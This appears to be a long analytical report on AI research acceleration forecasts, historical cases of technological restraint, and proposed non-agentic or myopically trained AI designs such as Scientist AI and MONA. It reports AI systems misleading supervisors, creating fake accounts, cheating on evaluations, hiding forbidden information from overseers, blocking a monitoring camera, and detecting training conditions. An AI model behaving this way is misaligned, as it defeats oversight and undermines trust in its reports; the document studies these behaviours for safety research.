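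Controlled experiments have found smaller effects. In February, METR's data suggested that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who benefit most from AI increasingly refuse to take part in a study that makes them do some tasks without it (METR, 2026). METR also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Everyone in METR's November pilot used AI, which avoids the first problem but means the pilot can't show how much faster they were than people without AI.

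### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Even an accurate estimate of today's speed-up, such as a doubling of the pace of research, wouldn't show whether progress will accelerate or slow down. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. If each improvement takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, each model arrives in 87% of the time the previous one took, and progress keeps accelerating. If each improvement takes 1.7 times as much research, each model takes 13% longer than the last, and progress slows down.

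Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. For now, AI mostly helps people with their research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

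Time horizons could also grow faster than the trend because long tasks are often collections of shorter ones, a possibility Cotra raised in March. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people, but a month of programming usually splits into parts that different people can do. If most long projects split this way, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length, with some planning the work and others carrying it out.

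Cotra doubts that splitting up long projects this way will fully work, because people on a long project rely on a shared understanding that is never written down. Dividing a six-month project clearly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. Agents are cheap to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they can write far more documentation than people do and might still get further this way than a human team could.

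### Forecasts for 2027 and later

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It uses three main milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. The second is a superhuman AI researcher. The company would rather do its research with this AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The third is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. An automated coder might not meet the standard for a highly capable agent, because it could still lack research judgment, but a superhuman AI researcher very probably would.

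| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder by mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland | Automated coder by November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (medians) |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

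The second row comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The third comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies also use targets to motivate staff and investors, so a target is weaker evidence than a forecast with stated probabilities.

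A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows how much these dates depend on today's speed-up. If u is the factor by which AI currently speeds up coding, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait for an automated coder is

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

months, where U is the speed-up at which coding counts as automated. Kokotajlo's median values are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. These give 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. If coders were only 1.04 times as fast, the bottom of METR's experimental range, the same formula would give spring 2030. If they were four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, it would give September 2027.

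The forecasts moved sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Applying METR's 80% to the extra progress gives a similar figure, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of an AI that beats top experts before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

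The researchers' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Those runs had unusually fast settings, so the result depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. When the researchers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The latest date comes from extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity.

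Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An error in the company's index or its staff surveys would affect more than one method. If AI's share of the acceleration is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the factor of 1.7 falls below 1.45, and much of the reason for the November revision disappears.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been some reasonably strong arguments that larger RL runs would bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that summer. Progress had sped up only moderately, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by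 a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

*AI 2027* has done fairly well for such a specific scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace, but that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted rate. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put that figure at 70–90%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule at the end of 2025, but if METR's estimate is right, it was five months ahead by November 2026.

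The scenario fits data from real work much less closely. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, it implies time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured internally. On METR's tasks, 80% horizons had grown at almost exactly the rate of a central version of the scenario's model. So the scenario's forecasters predicted benchmark progress quite accurately, but they could infer little from it about how reliably agents would do the work people gave them.

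Cotra's first forecast for 2026 may have been too low and the second too high. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, and in March raised the guess to over 100 hours. Reports in November put the horizon at about a working week, at the upper end of the first forecast and well short of the second. This comparison is rough because METR's newer tasks include more open-ended work than the software tasks Cotra had in mind.

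Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is nearly due. The company's definition, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research was sceptical of the forecast. Models that fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees would have to improve very quickly at open-ended research to meet that definition in time.

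## Whether the direction of research can be changed

People have held back valuable technologies for decades, and promising ideas in AI have been delayed just as long by the lack of a suitable computer chip. This history is evidence against the view, held by many people in the field, that nobody could deliberately slow AI research by much or redirect it because if one laboratory gave up a line of research, another would take it up.

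### Why research might follow its own course

Several groups often find a useful idea at about the same time. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led work on RLHF at OpenAI, pointed out that people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting more than once within two months of GPT-3's release. This technique gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Any one of its discoverers could have kept quiet without delaying the technique much.

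Rivals also supply what one company does not. DeepSeek, for instance, described an approach similar to o1's about four months after o1's release. Profit affects which methods companies keep using, since a company that refused to sell agents would lose business to one that sold them.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society as it does. Critics use the term mostly as an insult, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe has developed a version, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, that is hard to dismiss. In this version, people make real choices about technology, but states and companies compete, and those whose choices make them richer or stronger tend to displace the others or be copied by them. Over time, this competition leaves only a narrow range of paths open.

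This mechanism should be weak where competition is weak. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had no serious military rival and made few guns for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan was building a modern army.

The mechanism also explains large-scale trends better than small-scale details. Competition may push every great power to build railways without determining how wide the tracks are or who owns them. Dafoe therefore accepts that historians who trace a particular design to particular people can also be right. For AI, this would make capable systems of some kind very likely in the long run, but leave open which of several profitable designs comes first and whether it takes five years or fifteen.

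### Why early choices can last

The economist Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how small accidents can decide which technology wins. Suppose two engines, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10. Each sale makes that engine 1 point better for later buyers, because more mechanics learn to repair it. At first everyone buys their favourite. But once A is 11 sales ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead keeps growing.

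On average, one engine or the other reaches that point after 121 sales. Neither was better at the start, and nobody could have predicted the winner. Early on, persuading a dozen buyers could have decided which engine won. Once A is 100 sales ahead, winning back a buyer who prefers B would take a subsidy of more than 90 points, an effect of what economists call path dependence.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how an idea in AI research can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network's weights, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplication that neural networks need, and the main programming languages of AI, LISP and Prolog, suited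 systems based on logical rules. Deep networks only became practical in the 2000s, when researchers repurposed graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Backpropagation fits both views. People kept rediscovering it, as a determinist would expect, but it took about four decades to become useful. A delay that long would matter greatly to anyone trying to prepare for AI.

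This history is good evidence that research could have gone differently, but weaker evidence that anyone could have steered it. The graphics chips were a fluke, and people who played games largely paid for them. Governments did try to steer research, and Hooker mentions Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine, an American computer whose maker went bankrupt after losing its military funding. Both favoured logic programming, which turned out to be the wrong choice.

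*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful about deliberate influence. It recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also help create a market for those chips. But Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and makers need a use for it that will last longer than three years, so they design for methods that already have a market. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for mainstream networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once, because current chips are optimised for the Transformer networks behind today's language models.

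Even so, hardware does little to commit developers to agents rather than tools, because the same chips can run the same Transformer as either. Developers are committed more by what they have built on top of the hardware, including thousands of training environments and products that customers rely on.

David Collingridge described the resulting problem for policy in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In Arthur's example, a regulator could easily choose the winning engine after ten sales, but might not learn that it pollutes until after ten thousand. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives available. Applied to AI, his advice supports funding other designs before anyone is sure they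 will be needed.

### Technologies that people held back

People often decline to build things that would be profitable. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten valuable technologies whose progress seems to have slowed drastically because of concerns about safety or ethics. For example, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year. Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

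AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. The table below covers its three completed studies and two cases from Grace's list. The entries on secrecy and military value are rough judgements.

| Technology | What people held back | For how long | Cost of going ahead | Ease of doing it secretly | Military value |
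|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some gene-splicing experiments | About seven months, then several years of strict rules | Low | Easy | Some, for biological weapons |
| Human cloning | The birth of cloned people | Since 1997 | Fairly low | Possible for a while | Very little |
| Geoengineering | Outdoor experiments and use | Since 1974 | $1–10 billion a year | Very hard at full scale | Little |
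| Nuclear power | New plants in some countries | Decades, in Italy from 1987 | Billions per plant | Very hard | Indirect |
| Human challenge trials | Nearly all such trials | Since 1974 | Low | Hard, since regulators need the results | Little |
| Leading AI agents, for comparison | | | Billions | Data centres are visible, but their use is not | High |

The recombinant DNA case began in July 1974, when a group of American biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in February 1975, the US government issued guidelines in 1976, and regulators relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared. These measures changed how biologists did the research more than they delayed it. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so funders could enforce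 the rules. However, the Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person since. Grace points out that, without any explicit agreement, countries have avoided both cloning and genetically altering people, and that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But few people want a clone, and a country hoping to gain an advantage from cloning would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, whereas a new AI model can earn money within days.

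Geoengineering involves the largest sums. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year, with benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries have not done it because they don't know that the risks are small, and they don't know this because most climate scientists oppose the research and some environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. But norms in a small field can change quickly. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*.

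Restrictions on using a technology can also slow its development. AI Impacts reports that safety rules made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer, so they learned less about building them cheaply. This may apply only partly to AI, because a company can improve a model without releasing it. But the company would then lose the revenue that pays for the next model.

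In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using these trials for COVID-19 lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The ethics boards that approve research take the blame if a trial goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse approval. Russia and China only partly made up for this. They relaxed some of their rules on vaccine development and approved vaccines first, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

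### How far these cases apply to AI

The cases disprove the claim that people build every technology worth having. They are much weaker evidence against Dafoe's version of determinism, because hardly any of these technologies would have given one great power a decisive advantage over another. Biological weapons are the clearest exception, and the Soviet Union went ahead with them in secret.

AI Impacts has a similar doubt about its own evidence. Much of the benefit of nuclear power or faster vaccines would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how strongly any company or government was tempted to pursue them. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep a large share of the value they create.

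Partial success might also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. Italy's nuclear ban did some good even while France kept building, if two plants are about twice as dangerous as one. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban in one country would not protect anyone from a system built in another. Enforcement might be harder too, because inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction but may struggle to tell a data centre that trains AI from one that updates a search engine.

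On the other hand, training a leading model takes scarce chips and very large data centers, which makes it easier to control than gene splicing. AI Impacts argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists, so governments would find it easier to delay a system nobody has built than to recall one whose weights anyone can download.

Nobody can tell from these cases how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, which over-represents successes, but researchers probably also miss some successes because technologies that nobody built leave few records. The cases do show that people have restrained technologies for several years many times. A delay that long would substantially affect when highly capable AI agents arrive. It would be harder to achieve than in most of these cases because more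 money and military power depend on the result.

### Changing the order of arrival

People can also reduce risk without stopping anything, through differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies or delaying dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a principle that funders and regulators should consider how technologies affect one another's risks. Governments already do this in climate policy when they support low-emission technologies that can replace dirtier ones. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American policy institute IFP, applies similar reasoning to AI and argues that the United States should accelerate defensive technologies. Its precedents (nuclear fission, spaceflight and mRNA) all involved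 speeding something up, so they offer little evidence on whether governments can slow AI down.

Differential development works only if several conditions hold. People must be able to tell in advance which technologies protect and which endanger, which Collingridge thought difficult. The protective work must advance protection more than it speeds up dangerous work, and it must be work that others would not have done in time anyway. If the plan is to withhold a technology, rivals must not supply it instead. People must also adopt the protective technology once it exists.

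The simplest way to estimate the net effect of a project is

net gain = s(1 − p) − c(1 − q)

where s is how many months the project advances safety, c is how many months it advances agents' capability, and p and q are the chances that others would have made the same advances anyway.

Suppose a project advances safety by 2 months and agent capability by 3. Without the project, there is a 10% chance that others would have done the safety part and a 60% chance that they would have done the capability part. The project then adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 months of safety and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 months of capability, for a net gain of 0.6 months. If the chance that others would have done the capability part is only 20%, the project adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 months of capability, for a net loss of 0.6 months. The gain and loss are equal when that chance is 40%.

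Two people can agree on everything a project achieved and still disagree about whether it helped, because neither can observe what would have happened without it. The formula also treats a month of safety as equal in value to a month of capability, and assumes that others would have done the same work at the same time or never, when they might have done it a year later.

### Whether RLHF helped safety or capability more

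Christiano worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and defended that work in early 2023. He argued that researchers need a basic method that works before they can tackle harder problems, such as supervising AI whose work people can't judge. Many of the more ambitious proposals use the same components as RLHF. He also thought that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training on good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

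Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that people were reacting to a better underlying model with a convenient chat interface. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16.

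Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks. By his figures, RLHF would have had to advance safety by more than one or two months to be worthwhile, while by Christiano's figures a much smaller advance would be enough.

Later events support Christiano's view of how replaceable RLHF was. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a model of human preferences, the component that defines RLHF, so a major source of progress since 2024 did not depend on that component. That progress did depend on fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, which researchers had practiced in earlier work on RLHF. AI companies' rapid revenue growth fits Habryka's view that usable chatbots attract money, but we can't tell from it how much later the money would have come without RLHF.

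The safety benefits of RLHF look mixed. Christiano expected it to help researchers produce realistic examples of models misleading their supervisors, and by 2026 they had plenty of real ones to study. But training has not reliably prevented this behaviour, as the fake accounts created by Claude Mythos 5 show. RLHF probably brought capable AI forward by weeks or a few months. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how much of the later safety research needed it.

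### Whether it was good to improve agents early

In July 2023 Christiano argued that improving language-model agents early might be neutral or even good for safety. Part of his argument was that the agents of 2023 were mostly ordinary language models in a scaffold, which broke a job into steps that people could read and would approve of, given the goal. If better scaffolds made agents more useful, developers could reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which would be less likely to deceive anyone.

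The other part was about timing. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents. Christiano thought this left easy improvements waiting, which companies would make all at once when investment rose. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later. If speeding up AI by one day now gives back r days later, and a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net effect in present days is

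−1 + r · v

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5 for work on agents and v about 2, which gives exactly zero. He considered values of r from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, which would put the result between a loss of 1 day and a gain of 0.8 days. A later day is worth more because by then researchers can study dangerous behaviour in real systems and governments are more attentive. The argument can't apply to every kind of progress at once, since speeding up everything by a day brings the end point forward by a day.

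Habryka objected to the part about design. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, which would make the agents harder to check, and expected models' written reasoning to become less faithful. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference to agents' performance.

Habryka was right on this point, since much of agents' ability now comes from training on long tasks. Serious reward hacking appeared before agents became as useful as people, although Christiano had also written that it might come later. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's tests while agents still fell well short of people at open-ended research. Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would become steadily more important, and people can still read much of what an agent does.

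The argument about timing has held up better. Researchers in 2026 can study reward-seeking in real models, so an extra month now is probably worth more than two extra months were in 2023. Agents' time horizons also began doubling faster as investment grew, which is consistent with Christiano's argument if easy improvements were still available. But more compute for reinforcement learning and AI's own contribution to research could explain the faster doubling equally well, so nobody can tell how much slower later progress would have been if people had worked on agents earlier.

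Together, these results suggest that early work on readable scaffolds was roughly neutral, and that early work on training agents end to end was worse. Christiano strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. He mainly wanted to persuade evaluators to publish what they learned about agents' abilities, and guessed that publishing would do five to ten times as much good as harm. The evaluation team he was encouraging later became METR. Outsiders have learned much of what they know about the pace of progress from METR's published measurements, despite Anthropic's redactions.

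## Designs that limit or avoid agency

Redirecting AI research would require an alternative to highly capable agents. Researchers have proposed systems that only predict, training that limits how far ahead a model learns to plan, and restrictions on which abilities developers combine in one system. Each proposal raises the questions of whether the system would stay non-agentic as it grew more capable, how much performance it would lose, and whether a user could turn it into an agent with a simple scaffold.

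### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed proposal, Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates how likely that answer is by averaging over the theories.

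For example, suppose patients on a hospital ward keep falling ill, and the world model gives a 70% chance that the water is contaminated and a 30% chance that a virus is spreading. If shutting off the water would end the outbreak with probability 0.9 if the water is contaminated and 0.1 if a virus is spreading, the inference machine should calculate the overall probability of ending the outbreak this way as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The hospital then decides what to do.

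Bengio's team argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI restricts affordances and aims to eliminate goal-directedness, which the team defines as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Training a classifier to report accurate probabilities doesn't give it such a preference, but it acquires one if its mistakes about one category count double.

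*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design in more detail. It calls the central part the Predictor and sets requirements for its data and training.

Developers would mark each item of data as either a fact or a record that somebody said something. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs would count as facts. Developers would record a forum post reading "I would do anything to avoid being shut down" as something a certain person wrote on a certain date, and the Predictor would have to explain why someone might write that, whereas a language model trained on the same post learns to write similar sentences. The team has specified what this sorting must achieve but has not yet provided an algorithm for doing it.

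The design requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the process may reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The reason is that forecasts can influence events. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, plays for Brazil, and throws the game.

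Bengio and his co-authors illustrate consequence invariance with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor forecasts a probability from 25% to 75% for a step right, that becomes the true probability. A Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would always be accurate. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this because left and right are interchangeable here. The probability it gives for a step right from any position must equal the probability it gives for a step left from the opposite position, so at 0 it must forecast 50%. The protection is only partial, because a Predictor that pulled the marker back to 0 from both sides would also satisfy this rule.

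Self-fulfilling forecasts also require a choice between accurate answers. If forecasting a 5% chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm and forecasting 90% starts a run, both forecasts are accurate. The design leaves this choice to the scaffold, which must follow written criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) looks for a way to choose that leaves no room for discretion.

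### The guardrail and the safety bound

The Predictor can also check answers before anyone sees them. For each answer, the scaffold queries it about some harm H that the designers have specified and calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and the logit is the same function as in the tests of reward-seeking. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30%. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, Δ is about 3.7. With α set at 0.1, the scaffold would release an answer only if it raised a 1% risk to no more than about 1.1%.

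Developers could apply the same check to another company's agent by querying the Predictor about each action the agent proposes. Even a quite accurate guardrail of this kind can disrupt many tasks by blocking harmless actions. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, about 63% of tasks that take 100 such actions would run into at least one false alarm.

The 2026 paper's main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of H too far even with the guardrail in place:

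P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors were grouped by their score on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof matters less than the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risk on many separate queries in a coordinated way, which would very rarely happen by chance, and that nothing in consequence-invariant training favours such Predictors. If a harmful plan needed 50 underestimates and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the odds would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. But errors in a neural network are often far from independent, and a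 single learned bias, such as underrating risks from one kind of source, could cause all 50. Nobody has measured R or C for a real system, and randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so researchers could hardly find enough good ones to measure what share are dangerous.

The bound also covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, unintentional errors, deliberately misleading queries, interacting Predictors, or agents built on a Predictor.

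### What LawZero has produced so far

LawZero's published work is mostly theory. In November its research page listed one set of experiments, which used existing language models. LawZero's researchers disturbed a model's activations during one sentence, by switching some off or adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could all do this, often perfectly. They could also learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. Some developers switch off activations during training but not afterwards, so a model might be able to use such a signal to detect that it is in training. These results are a warning about current models, but they aren't evidence that Scientist AI works.

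The page listed no test of a trained Predictor. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training parts of the system at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

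Without results, nobody can say how much performance the design gives up. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that accuracy and safety involve no trade-off, because the same honesty produces both. That may be true for answering questions, but consequence-invariance rules out rewarding a model for the consequences of its actions, which is how developers now teach agents to do long tasks. A Predictor might answer questions about software well and still be worse than today's agents at completing a month-long project.

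### Limiting how far ahead training rewards planning

MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, keeps the agent but changes what it learns to plan for. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary policy-gradient training, a high final score also reinforces any earlier action that set up a cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this link. Written in the same form as the earlier update rule, theirs is

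Δθ = η · Σₜ (rₜ + Aₜ − bₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here rₜ is the immediate reward for step t, Aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later, and bₜ is a baseline. Nothing that happens after step t affects how strongly training reinforces that step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment with MONA, a model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, and the code then earns 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1.0 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL reinforces the trivial tests because their total reward is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the thorough ones. MONA scores the test-writing step only on its own reward, which is 0.9 either way, so it gives the model no reason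 to make its tests easier.

| Environment | The agent's job | What ordinary RL taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests, then code that passes them | Trivial tests and poor code | Better code, despite a lower measured reward |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary | To decide about as well as possible without it |
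| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and score twice | To push in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid world. Heath (2026) reanalysed the team's published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and reported that, in an extra experiment with neural networks on the grid, ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

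The overseer must not base its approval on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval signal, hidden references to nationality reappeared. The safest approval depends on whether the overseer could complete the task from that point. Letting the overseer predict how useful a step will be gives the agent more freedom, and they expect this to work best in many cases. If the overseer waits to see the final reward before approving, the method becomes ordinary RL.

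Human approval of every step would be expensive, so Heath tried training a model to supply it. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Agents that had barely learned the task had probably not learned to cheat either, so the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that learned approval would stay safe in full training.

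To avoid bad strategies that people can't recognise, MONA also gives up good strategies that people can't recognise, and better engineering can't remove this drawback. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA's developers don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider the risks still limited.

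MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answers. Each step must therefore be too small for the agent to do serious damage, which gets harder to ensure as agents improve and can do more in one step. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and it may have learned a tendency to cheat from other training. A MONA system is already an agent, so users don't need to turn it into one, and anyone with access to the weights could resume ordinary RL.

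### Scoring steps instead of outcomes

MONA builds on process supervision, an older idea of scoring each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested it on mathematics. The researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of individual steps and another on whether final answers were right, then used each to pick the best of many attempts. The step-based model picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the outcome-based one.

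Scoring each step separately doesn't prevent cheating by itself. In both of MONA's language-model environments, the agent trained with ordinary RL also received a score for each step, but it still cheated because the reward for the last step reinforced the step before it.

Step scores are also hard to obtain outside fields like mathematics. DeepSeek tried a reward model that scores steps while developing R1 but gave it up, partly because it is difficult to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one is correct, and partly because of reward hacking, which also led it to avoid other neural reward models. Many developers also generate step scores automatically by checking how often a step leads to a correct final answer. This saves labour but makes the reward depend on outcomes again, which is incompatible with MONA.

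### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can also choose whether a model reasons in words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Letting a model pass that state directly from one step of reasoning to the next might therefore make it more capable, but people could no longer read the reasoning. Researchers at Meta demonstrated a version of this method in 2024 with a system called Coconut.

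Keeping a model's reasoning in ordinary language has so far reduced performance only a little. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for not mixing languages as it reasoned, its performance fell slightly. The loss could become much larger if reasoning without words turns out to work better on long tasks. Companies that kept their models' reasoning readable would then be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't.

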